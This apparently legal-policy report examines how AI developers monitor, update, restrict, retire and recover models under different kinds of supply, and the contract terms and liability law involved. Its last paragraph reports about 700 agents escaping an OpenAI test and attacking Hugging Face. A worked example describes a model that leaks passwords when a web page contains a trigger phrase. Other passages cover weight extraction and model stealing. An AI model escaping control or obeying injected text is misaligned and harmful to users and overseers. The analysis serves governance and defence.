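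Although the computers are on the customer's premises, this arrangement is more like a cloud service than a customer-held copy. Cornelißen (2026) points out in the German trade article *Claude on-premises* that AWS and Anthropic still decide which models run there and whether to switch one off. The companies' announcements do not specify who owns the weights or describe running the system without an outside connection. Cornelißen also found no independent check of AWS's claim that its staff can't reach the customer's data.

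Google Cloud offers Gemini, Google's main family of models, to customers who need it on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes one version, which Cirrascale Cloud Services sells, as a Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia chips. This version resembles a leased robot more than the other products do, because the customer can use the sealed machine but isn't supposed to open it.

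The chipmaker NVIDIA gives up far more control. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that American government agencies can run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated networks, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. NVIDIA would therefore have little basis for demanding those weights back.

### The six powers compared

The table compares four ways of supplying a model. It assumes that the isolated copy has no special technical locks.

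| Power | Hosted access | Another company's cloud | Customer-held copy on an isolated network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how customers use it | Yes. Requests pass through machines the developer manages, though it may have promised not to keep records | Partly. The cloud company holds the records and may not share them | No, unless the customer hands over its logs | No. Users owe the developer no reports |
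| Change it | Yes. One update reaches everyone | Yes, if the cloud company installs the update | Only if the customer installs the update | No. The developer can publish a new version but can't alter the old one |
| Restrict its use | Yes. The developer can limit users, features or the number of requests | Partly. The developer can train the model to refuse, but the cloud company enforces the rules on accounts | Only through the contract and limits built in beforehand, which the customer may be able to remove | Only through the licence. Users can retrain the model to remove its limits |
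| Replace it | Yes. The developer can send all requests to another model | Yes, with the cloud company's help | Only if the customer accepts a new copy and deletes the old one | No. The old version stays in circulation |
| Stop it | Yes, without asking anyone | Yes, if the cloud company agrees to cut off access | Only if the customer shuts it down | No |
| Recover it so that no working copy remains | The customer has no copy to return, but someone may have stolen or imitated the model | The cloud company must delete its copies, and theft or imitation remains possible | Only by relying on the customer's word or an audit, and neither can rule out a hidden copy | No |

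A developer loses the most control when a copy of its model runs on an isolated network. A cloud company is bound by its contract with the developer, has a connection to the machines, and employs people who can act on a request the same day. On an isolated network, only employees of the customer or its contractor can act, and they may be the people whose use of the model worries the developer.

A "yes" under hosted access also needs caution, because developers often rent the computers on which they host their models. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they run models in other companies' data centres. A developer can then manage the software closely and still depend on another company for physical security.

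### Why a developer cannot recover every copy

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may never find out unless the thief left traces or the copy turns up somewhere, because the developer still has the original. The theft of a leased robot is easier to notice because it leaves the owner's fleet one robot short.

Encryption protects weights in storage, but the computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. According to *CloakLM*, the weights are then vulnerable because common software keeps them in large unbroken blocks of the chip's memory for as long as the service runs and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker who can read that memory has a good chance of reassembling the model. *CloakLM* proposes splitting the weights into pieces and shuffling them, which makes reassembly harder but leaves the weights in memory.

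An employee or contractor with legitimate access can leak a model file without any break-in. A developer can prepare for this by watermarking the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on encrypted model files, describes watermarks as patterns hidden in the weights or in the model's behaviour that let a developer prove that a model is its own. If each customer's copy had a different watermark, the developer might also be able to tell which customer had leaked it. Watermarks do not prevent anyone from running a leaked copy.

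A contract that requires the customer to delete "the model" might not cover modified versions or other models that contain parts of it. A customer that retrains a model on its own documents ends up with a different file, but the new version may behave in much the same way and have the same faults. Shevlane also mentions users who copy the weights of only some layers into another model. A drafter should name such derivatives expressly, although an inspector might struggle to recognise one under a new name.

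Someone can imitate a model without having its weights, by sending it many requests, collecting the answers and training a new model to produce similar ones. Shevlane calls this "model stealing" and suggests that a developer could limit it with quotas on requests. But a large customer may have good reasons to send millions of requests, and an imitator can avoid quotas by using many accounts. The new model may be less capable than the original, but nothing in the table would affect it, and it would keep working even if the developer deleted every copy of the original weights. Hosted access therefore makes recovery unnecessary only if nobody has copied the model in one of these ways.

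### Locks for a copy the customer holds

Encrypted weights, hardware that proves which software it is running, and licence keys that expire can give a customer-held copy some of the properties of a leased machine. They work best together. A typical arrangement would run like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file. The customer can copy the file but can't use it without the key.
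2. The customer's computer loads the approved software into a protected area of its processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The developer's server checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
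5. The computer decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests.
6. The key expires after a fixed period. To go on using the model, the customer needs a new key, and the developer can refuse to issue one.

*Amulet* (2025) describes most of the first five steps for models on users' own devices, but the download comes after the check. The sixth step is an old practice from software licensing. Shevlane wrote in 2022 that a time-limited key could let a developer revoke access to a local copy, but he expected this to be less secure than cutting off a hosted customer.

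Encrypting a model's weights protects them during delivery to the customer and while they are stored on a disk. If a courier loses the drive or an employee copies the file, nobody can run the model without the key. But the protection normally ends when the computer decrypts the weights, so a customer who can read the computer's memory at that point can copy them.

In principle, a computer could run a model while its weights stayed encrypted, using a method called homomorphic encryption. *CryptoTensors* reports that this takes several minutes for one pass through a model with about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A language model needs roughly one pass for each word or piece of a word it writes, so at three minutes a pass, an answer of 500 pieces would take 25 hours.

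File encryption is mature, but the tools for running encrypted models are less so. According to *CryptoTensors*, existing products such as Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML work only with particular file formats and their makers' own software. The paper proposes a new file format for large language models that is meant to avoid these restrictions.

The check in steps 2 and 3 is called remote attestation. Spot checks its own software in a similar way when it starts up. Attestation gives the developer signed evidence of what software the customer's machine is running, so the developer can withhold the key if that software isn't the approved version. The approved software could block certain requests and any export of the weights, and keep a log. The developer would then regain some of its power to restrict the model, and perhaps to see how the customer uses it.

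For this to work, the developer must trust the chip's maker, and the protected area must withstand attacks by a customer who has the machine in its own building and plenty of time. The approved software must also have no flaws that would leak the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a full system needs encrypted memory and tight limits on what can pass in and out. Attestation also can't show that the model is safe, because it would confirm that a machine is running the approved version even if that version had a dangerous fault.

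Large models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), and protection for these is newer than for ordinary processors. *Amulet* assumes that the GPU lies outside the protected area, so it scrambles the weights before the GPU works on them. Newer chips can include the GPU in the protected area. In April 2026 NVIDIA described a Google Cloud service, then still in preview, as the first cloud offering to protect work on its Blackwell chips in this way. Google Cloud has since quoted a customer, Vertebrae, that chose the service because it needed signed proof covering both the processor and the GPU. These products are on sale, but companies mostly buy them to hide their data from a cloud operator. A developer would use them to hide weights from a customer who physically holds the machine, which is harder.

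An expiring key is the nearest equivalent to the end of a lease. If the developer does nothing, the model stops when the key expires, even if the customer objects. The developer also learns from each renewal that a particular machine is still in use, so it can count its licensed copies much as a robot owner counts its fleet.

The method works only if the machine discards the old key and the customer cannot set its clock back. It also fails if someone has extracted the decrypted weights, because an extracted copy needs no key. On an isolated network, someone has to carry each new key in by hand, which favours long periods between renewals. A developer that chooses 90 days may have to wait that long for a dangerous copy to stop, but if it chooses one day, a fault in its server could shut down every customer's copy within a day.

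Expiring credentials are routine for hosted services. Anthropic's platform on AWS, for instance, offers access keys that last at most 12 hours. Expiring keys for the weights themselves seem to be much less developed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to one device so that they can't run on another, and calls the idea novel to its authors' knowledge. That claim is probably too strong, since Shevlane had already cited work from 2020 and 2021 in which a model performs well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. But researchers were still presenting the idea as new in August 2026, which suggests that customers can't yet buy it as a standard product.

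According to the headline about the Gemini server, the model will "vanish when you pull the plug". Presumably the decrypted weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. That would protect the weights if someone carried the server away. It wouldn't help a developer whose customer refuses to turn the server off, so it doesn't replace an expiring key.

### A dangerous fault in one model

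Suppose a developer learns that its model will reveal any passwords it has access to if it reads a web page containing a certain phrase. The developer has 10,000 customers with hosted access and has licensed 40 customer-held copies. It has also published the weights, and nobody knows how many people have downloaded them. Few developers would supply one model in all three ways, but this example lets us follow the same fault through each.

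The developer can protect the 10,000 hosted customers on Monday. It might start by adding a filter that blocks the phrase, which could take an hour or two. If attackers find other wordings, it can move everyone to an older model without the fault or shut the service down. A proper repair means retraining and testing the model, which could take weeks, but all 10,000 customers will get the repaired version as soon as it is ready. If some customers had reached the model through another company's cloud, the developer would also need that company to act.

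The developer may not be able to tell which hosted customers have already lost passwords. It can search its records for the phrase, but if it keeps records for 30 days and the model has been in use for six months, it has no evidence for the first five months. Customers who agreed to zero retention would have to search their own records.

Only 40 copies are licensed, so the developer should begin by calling everyone who holds one. Most customers would probably want to stop a model that gives away their passwords, and could do so that day. The locks matter for customers who can't be reached, don't believe the warning or can't manage without the model.

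Say that 12 of the copies are on connected machines and need a new key every day. Another 18 are on isolated networks with 90-day keys, and their renewal dates are spread evenly over the period. The other 10 come from older contracts and have no expiring key. If the developer stops issuing keys and no customer cooperates, the count looks like this:

| Group | Stopped after 1 day | Stopped after 30 days | Stopped after 90 days |
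|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hosted customers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 copies with daily keys | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 18 isolated copies with 90-day keys | 0 or 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 copies without expiring keys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Downloaded copies | Unknown, probably very few | Unknown | Unknown |

Without the customers' help, the developer can stop 18 of the 40 licensed copies within a month and 30 within three months. It can't stop the other 10, and may have to ask a court to order their owners to shut them down. These figures assume that the locks work and that no customer has extracted the weights.

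A faulty copy still needs repair after it is stopped. The connected machines could download a repaired version overnight. On the isolated networks, the repair might take weeks longer, because someone has to bring in the new weights and the customer will probably want to test them before relying on them. Some customers would keep running the faulty model in the meantime if their keys allowed it.

The developer has the least control over downloaded copies. It can publish a warning and a repaired version, and it can ask the websites that distribute the old weights to remove them. Careful users will probably switch within days. The developer would learn little about the remaining users from a download count, because one person may download the file and never run it, while another may install it on 1,000 machines. Other people may have retrained the model and published it under new names, and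 the developer would have to test each version to find out whether it still has the fault.

By Tuesday morning the developer could truthfully announce that it had protected at least 10,012 of its 10,040 customers, or 99.7 per cent. That figure excludes the people who downloaded the weights, because the developer has no relationship with them. They could be running more faulty copies than all the customers combined.

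## What AI developers' contracts promise today

The developer in the password example could protect its hosted customers within a day, but standard business terms mostly don't require it to.

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* covers business use of its models. Clause numbers here refer to the May 2025 version. A version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced it, and its numbering may differ. The newer version has the same right to leave after a cut in service and the same exclusion of indirect losses, according to quotations on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated 17 June 2025 and still in force in November 2026, cover business use of Claude. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add more detailed terms for particular products.

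### Changing and repairing a model

Both developers keep ownership, just as a robot lessor does. OpenAI gives the customer a limited right to use its services and transfers no ownership (9.1), and Anthropic grants no intellectual property rights beyond those it states (F). The customer does own the answers the model produces.

OpenAI may update its services without the customer's consent. If an update materially reduces the services' functionality, OpenAI must tell the customer, which then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with thirty days' notice (2.3). Five days is very little time to find out whether a changed model still handles insurance claims properly. The clause also refers only to reduced functionality, so it might not apply to a model that can do all the same tasks but has become less safe.

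When the agreement ends, the customer must immediately pay any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment, unless it ended the agreement "for cause" (11.3). Leaving under clause 2.3 probably doesn't qualify, because OpenAI doesn't breach the contract by making an update that the contract allows. A customer that has committed to spend $1.2 million in a year, and has spent $400,000 when an update makes the service worse, could leave and still owe the other $800,000. A customer with bargaining power should have this payment waived in its order form, which ranks above the standard terms (16.2).

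Anthropic's terms have no clause on changes to models. The customer can end the contract at any time by giving notice, and Anthropic can end it for any reason on thirty days' notice (I.2.a).

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects (12.1), but declines to guarantee "that defects will be corrected" (12.2). Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and "as available", and does not promise that they will run without interruption (L.2). Neither contract sets a level of uptime or requires the developer to fix unsafe behaviour. A developer that knew its model leaked passwords could probably leave it running without breaching these terms, unless its documentation ruled this out.

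OpenAI accepts a continuing duty on security. It must follow its published security measures (clause 5.1) and, on request, give the customer an independent auditor's report once a year (clause 5.2). If it breaches clause 5.1, the customer can claim for indirect losses that the contract otherwise excludes, but only up to the general liability cap. These terms would help the customer more if an intruder got into OpenAI's systems than if OpenAI had trained a model badly.

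### Monitoring and suspension

OpenAI may use a customer's prompts and answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer agrees (4.2). The agreement sets no limit on how long OpenAI can keep this data while the contract runs. OpenAI must delete it within thirty days after the contract ends, except for content that broke its rules or that the law requires it to keep (11.3).

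According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes what customers send and receive through its API within 30 days. If its automated checks flag a breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, it may keep and review a customer's traffic even if it has agreed to keep nothing (section F of the specific terms). Its stated reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI, by contrast, announced a system in August 2026 to check traffic for safety without keeping prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

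Both contracts allow the developer to monitor but don't require it. No clause obliges Anthropic to act on what its automated checks find. Customers, however, must judge whether the model's answers suit their purposes (OpenAI 4.3, Anthropic D.3). OpenAI's service terms also make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, such as making purchases, and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task" (section 14). A customer can reasonably set limits and check an agent's work, but it can't do all the oversight because it can't see how OpenAI trained the model or what other customers have reported.

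The suspension clauses mostly concern customer misconduct. OpenAI may suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if there is a "Security Emergency" (8.2), defined as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to harm. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, which the customer cannot do if the model itself is faulty.

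Anthropic's list of grounds (I.3) includes a risk to its services, a breach by the customer, a legal prohibition, the loss of a supplier and even a material increase in the cost of providing the service. It doesn't name a dangerous model either. Both companies could probably withdraw such a model anyway, OpenAI because its definition is broad and Anthropic because it promises so little availability. A drafter should still name dangerous models as a ground, so that a developer facing an urgent fault doesn't have to argue about its right to withdraw the model.

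Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that the company withdrew Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. A business that had already moved its work to Fable 5 could claim nothing for those 19 days under the wording of clause I.3.

### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a year old, on 30 November. The 61 days' notice was one day more than the minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. Anthropic recommended switching to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which seems to have been released only two days before the notice.

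Customers had to do more than change the model's name in their programs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells customers coming from older models to set the model's effort level explicitly, remove several outdated headers from their requests and move the answer-format setting. Newer Claude models also reject custom values for "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. A company that had used a low temperature to get consistent answers would have to rely on written instructions to the model instead, then test whether they worked as well.

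Some customers have customers of their own who must also do this work. When Anthropic retired two earlier models in June 2026, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any workflow using either model would fail. Make suggested replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic could retire as early as February 2027.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised customers at least six months' notice before its newer models were retired, and a date, at least a year after launch, until which each would remain available. In June 2025, Anthropic gave just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but six weeks later it gave 76 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic could shorten the period because it had made the promise on a documentation page, which its commercial terms do not list among the documents that form part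 of the contract. The current 60 days is still longer than the 30 days' notice Anthropic must give to end the whole contract.

OpenAI's published minimum notice before a shutdown is six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster one. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for API customers on 14 January 2027, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models, and the six-month minimum was already in the August text of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. Versions that customers have retrained on their own data shut down on the same day as the original.

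A customer might argue that the six-month minimum notice period is part of the documentation that OpenAI's services must match under clause 12.1. OpenAI could reply that the warranty covers how the services work, not how long each model stays available. Stating the notice period in the order form would avoid this dispute.

OpenAI's earlier handling of GPT-4o shows how little an informal assurance protects users. In August 2025 the company removed the model from the consumer version of ChatGPT without notice, then restored it after users complained. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired the model (Willison, 2025). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of its retirement (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers could keep using the model in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o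 and other ChatGPT models*.

A developer can retire a model without destroying it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a record of its answers. The company says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

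Anthropic presumably still has the weights of Sonnet 4.5, but its customers have no right to use them. The company says only that it hopes to make old models available again at some point. A customer could ask for more, such as temporary access to the old model if the replacement turns out to have a dangerous fault. Anthropic could meet that request more easily than a robot company could rebuild a fleet it had scrapped. OpenAI sometimes offers something similar by selling dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

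### Cloud companies and downloaded models

A customer that gets Claude through a cloud company depends on two suppliers. Under its specific terms, Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud company's platform, and changes there may materially affect the customer's use of Claude (D.1). Anthropic (2024) also required customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud to accept a contract with Anthropic itself. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it runs, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to check those dates instead of waiting for an email.

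A cloud company can give much less notice than a model's developer. DigitalOcean, which hosts models from other companies, gives 14 days' notice by email before it removes one. It typically supports the two or three latest stable versions of a model. A customer could therefore have two weeks to replace a model that its developer had no plans to retire. If the model has open weights, as Meta's Llama models do, the customer can still run it somewhere else.

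Open-weight licences treat ownership differently and include no commitment to upkeep. The Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence under which OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, gives anyone a permanent and irrevocable copyright licence to use, change and share the material (section 2), so the user faces no retirement date. But the supplier provides the material "as is" (section 7) and accepts almost no liability for damage (section 8). Section 9 lets anyone who redistributes the material sell support or a warranty, on their own responsibility. A company that neither developed nor owns the model could therefore maintain it for a fee.

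OpenAI's terms for software that customers install on their own machines are closer to a lease. Under section 10 of its service terms, the customer may not modify or redistribute the software. The licence ends with the contract or whenever OpenAI gives written notice, and the customer must then permanently delete every copy. Section 10 does not require proof of deletion or allow OpenAI to inspect the machines. Customers use this software to connect to OpenAI's services, so an undeleted copy would matter less than a copy of the model weights. A developer that reused the clause for weights would need to add a way to check compliance.

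### Copyright claims and injury claims

Suppose a company builds a maintenance assistant on a hosted model and sells it to factories. In the past twelve months it has paid the model's developer $30,000, as much as the Spot customer in the earlier example paid in rent. A publisher sues the company because the assistant's instructions copied one of the publisher's manuals, and wins $400,000.

Both developers promise to cover claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, and the liability cap does not apply to either promise. If no exclusion applies, the developer pays the whole $400,000. OpenAI also agrees not to weaken this protection materially without the customer's written consent (13.1), but it makes no such promise about changes to the models.

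Neither developer pays if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing, or for trademark claims over using output in trade. OpenAI also doesn't pay if the customer turned off or ignored its filters or other safety features. Both also exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other technology. Anthropic's exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination (K.3). OpenAI's applies "where" the customer modified the output or used it with another company's products, whether or not this caused the infringement. The maintenance assistant puts the model's answers into the company's own software, so OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing. A customer should therefore ask OpenAI for Anthropic's narrower wording.

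Now suppose the assistant tells a technician that a machine is safe to open when it isn't, and the machine crushes his hand. He sues the company and wins the same $400,000, but neither developer's indemnity covers injury.

The company would need some other claim against the developer. Anthropic disclaims any promise that answers are accurate, excludes indirect losses and caps its liability for other losses at the past twelve months' fees (L.3). Under these terms, the company would probably recover nothing and could recover at most $30,000. OpenAI's contract has a similar exclusion and cap (14.1 and 14.2), but neither applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These limits would also apply if the bad advice had injured nobody but had cost the company $400,000 in lost production. A court might not uphold them.

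If the technician sued OpenAI directly, the maintenance company could be worse off. Under clause 13.2, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application or its content, which includes the model's answers. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the company could have to reimburse OpenAI for the full $400,000, even though OpenAI's model gave the wrong answer. Anthropic requires less. Its customers indemnify it for claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks its rules (K.2), and the maintenance company may have done nothing wrong in either respect.

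Features still in testing come with even less protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for them (12.3), and Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower.

### Robot leases and AI terms compared

| Term | The two robot leases | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owner keeps title | OpenAI keeps it (9.1) | Anthropic keeps it (F) | Licensor keeps copyright, but users get a permanent licence (2) |
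| Repair | Boston Dynamics fixes defects; United Robotics Group does all maintenance | Services must match documentation (12.1), but no guarantee that OpenAI will correct defects (12.2) | No duty (L.2) | No duty (7) |
| Monitoring | Owner may use log data, but need not review it | OpenAI may check for abuse (4.2), but need not | Anthropic may review traffic for its strongest models (specific terms, F), but need not | None |
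| Ending supply | Owner may end the contract for default or other good cause | Six months' notice for main models, by published policy | 60 days for a model, by published policy; 30 days for the whole contract (I.2.a) | Licensor cannot revoke the copyright licence (2) |
| Injury to outsiders | Boston Dynamics covers harm caused only by defects; United Robotics Group answers for its own fault | No cover, and customer may have to indemnify OpenAI (13.2) | No cover (K.1) | No cover (8) |
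| Liability cap | Boston Dynamics: twelve months' payments. United Robotics Group: none for injuries it culpably causes | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities and gross negligence (14.2) | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities (L.3) | Almost no liability (8) |

The two developers' terms largely confirm the suspicion that they reserve strong rights to monitor, change and withdraw their models but accept few duties to do so. The exceptions concern copyright and security, along with OpenAI's promise that its services will match their documentation. The developers' copyright indemnities have no cap, so they are evidently willing to accept large liabilities in a standard contract, but they have not done so for injuries.

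The robot leases' clearest advantage over AI developers' contracts is that they require the owner to fix defects. They are no better on monitoring, safety updates or recalls. A customer that wants an AI developer to fix defects will have to negotiate for that duty, and the two will first have to agree on what counts as a defect in a model.

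## When keeping control makes a supplier liable for harm

Courts and legislatures, not contracts, decide what a supplier owes an injured third party. American courts hold companies liable for harm from the machines they lease mainly because supplying machines is their business. The European Union has gone further and tied part of a supplier's liability to the control it keeps after delivery.

### Leased machines in American law

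Under strict liability, a company can be held liable for harm caused by a defective product even if no one proves the company was careless. American courts first applied this rule to companies that made or sold products, and in the 1960s they had to decide whether it also covered companies that only rented them out.

In *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing* (1965), a rented truck's brakes failed, and the crash injured an employee of the company that had rented it from Hertz. New Jersey's highest court held that Hertz had impliedly promised that its trucks were fit for the road, and that the promise lasted for the whole rental. The court reasoned that customers rely on a rental company to supply a safe vehicle, and that keeping the same trucks in constant use exposes the public to at least as much danger as selling them would. Hertz had agreed to maintain the trucks, but the court held that the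 promise did not depend on that agreement. Under this reasoning, a robot provider could not escape liability just by leaving maintenance to the customer.

California's highest court reached a similar result in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970). An aircraft mechanic was climbing a ladder on a fuel truck that Shell had leased to his employer when the ladder's legs split. The court saw no substantial difference between selling and leasing, since a lessor also puts products on the market knowing that people will use them without checking for defects. It applied strict liability only to lessors in the business of leasing, so a firm that lends a neighbour a forklift for the afternoon would not be strictly liable.

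The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the rule in section 20 of its *Restatement Third of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 20 treats a commercial lessor as a distributor of the product. It also covers contracts that combine products with services, if the product part would qualify by itself, so a company that leases out robots is still a distributor when the lease includes maintenance and software. A provider that runs the robots itself and sells only completed picks might fall outside the section. Anyone injured by the robots would then normally have to prove that the provider was negligent.

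Massachusetts, whose law governs the Spot lease, has no separate doctrine of strict product liability. Its courts reach nearly the same result through warranty law.

Courts usually don't hold a lessor liable if it only provides the money. In *Nath v. National Equipment Leasing* (1981), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a finance company was not strictly liable for a machine it had bought and leased at a customer's request. A finance company doesn't choose or market the machine, and has no continuing relationship with the manufacturer that it could use to press for a safer design.

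The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, protects vehicle rental companies from laws in some states that make a vehicle's owner pay for accidents its driver causes. A rental company is not liable merely "by reason of being the owner", provided that it was not itself negligent or guilty of a crime. A company that rented out a truck with worn brakes could still be liable for its own carelessness, and probably also for supplying a defective product. The amendment covers only vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it would protect a company that leases out delivery vans but not one that leases out Spot robots.

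A company that leases robots commercially is strictly liable for defects whether or not it can update or monitor the robots, so it has little reason to give up control of them. However, if it takes on maintenance, a careless repair can give the injured person a second claim.

### Information, access and the duty to recall

*Proximity-Driven Liability*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2013), argued that companies could owe more to the people their products endanger as they gain more information about, access to and control over those products after sale. Smith called this combination "proximity". The *Restatement* had warned that making companies tell customers about every newly discovered risk could impose "potentially crushing burdens". Smith pointed out that Microsoft was already updating his computer several times a month, so the cost of reaching customers might no longer be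 a good excuse for not warning them.

Smith wrote mainly about cars, but his other examples show that companies already had remote access to other products they had sold. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the editions were unauthorised. Smith thought this kind of access could support several claims against a company, including failure to warn people after sale, failure to update the product and carelessly enabling someone else to do harm. He counted companies that lease products as sellers, and thought companies that operate them might count too.

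He was predicting where the law would go, but courts have largely refused to go that far on recalls. Bexis, a defence-side writer on the *Drug & Device Law* blog, has collected decisions from dozens of states rejecting any general duty to recall a dangerous product. Under Section 11 of the *Restatement*, a company is liable over a recall only if it ignored a government order to recall the product or started a recall voluntarily and carried it out carelessly.

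New York's highest court refused to create a duty to recall or refit a lift machine in *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010). The Kansas Supreme Court said in *Patton v. Hutchinson* (1993) that a manufacturer may have a duty to make reasonable efforts to warn after a sale, but it left recalls to the legislature and government agencies. Illinois rejects both duties. Bexis argues the defendants' case, but the decisions cover products as different as tractors, medicines and toasters, so they are hard to dismiss as a quirk of one industry.

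The courts reason that finding and replacing mass-market products can be enormously expensive, and that a manufacturer might have to recall every old model each time it made a safer one. They add that agencies can gather more evidence than a judge about how a recall would affect the product's other users.

The cost argument is weak for a hosted AI model. The developer in the password example could withdraw its model from 10,000 customers without finding or collecting anything. The argument about agencies is stronger, because a court that ordered a withdrawal would affect thousands of businesses that weren't part of the case. A sudden shut-off can itself injure people who depend on a system, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued.

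A person injured by a hosted model might not need to show that the developer had a duty to recall it. The developer runs the model again for each request, so she could argue that the developer supplied a defective product on the day she was hurt, when it already knew about the fault. Someone injured by a leased robot could make a similar argument from *Cintrone*, where the promise of fitness lasted throughout the rental. Most of the recall cases concern goods that had left the manufacturer's hands years earlier, so they don't clearly rule out either argument.

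Smith's argument is stronger for warnings. Under section 10 of the *Restatement*, a company may have to warn people after sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify and effectively reach the people in danger, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A developer with a list of customers and a connection to each of them could hardly deny that it can reach them. One that has published its model's weights could reasonably say that it doesn't know who has them, though it could still post a notice.

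Under the rule on voluntary recalls, a supplier that promises to withdraw unsafe systems and then does it badly could be liable to outsiders as well as to its customer. Its lawyers may therefore advise against making any such promise. A drafter can reduce this worry by stating exactly what the supplier must do and how quickly, which is much less risky for the supplier than an open promise to "ensure safety".

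### Whether an AI model is a product

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), strict liability applies to products, but American courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the app was a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), but the federal judge let the product liability claims go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it.

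That distinction will be hard to apply to a model that gives bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. A developer will compare its model to the encyclopedia, while the injured person will compare it to a faulty instrument because the model calculated her answer and no author wrote it.

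In *Garcia*, the judge assumed that the facts Garcia alleged were true and decided only that the case could continue. The judge refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025 (National Law Review), and Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

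The next important ruling may come from California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a separate California suit by a Florida pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical answers led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

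If American courts keep treating hosted software as a service, a developer may be less exposed to strict liability when it hosts a model than when it gives the customer a copy, because a copy is closer to ordinary goods. The developer with the most control would then face the weaker form of liability, which seems backwards. The law is probably clearest for a customer-held copy supplied inside a leased machine, because section 20 already covers machines supplied with services.

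### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also control a dangerous system that it has not supplied to anyone. In July 2026 about 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

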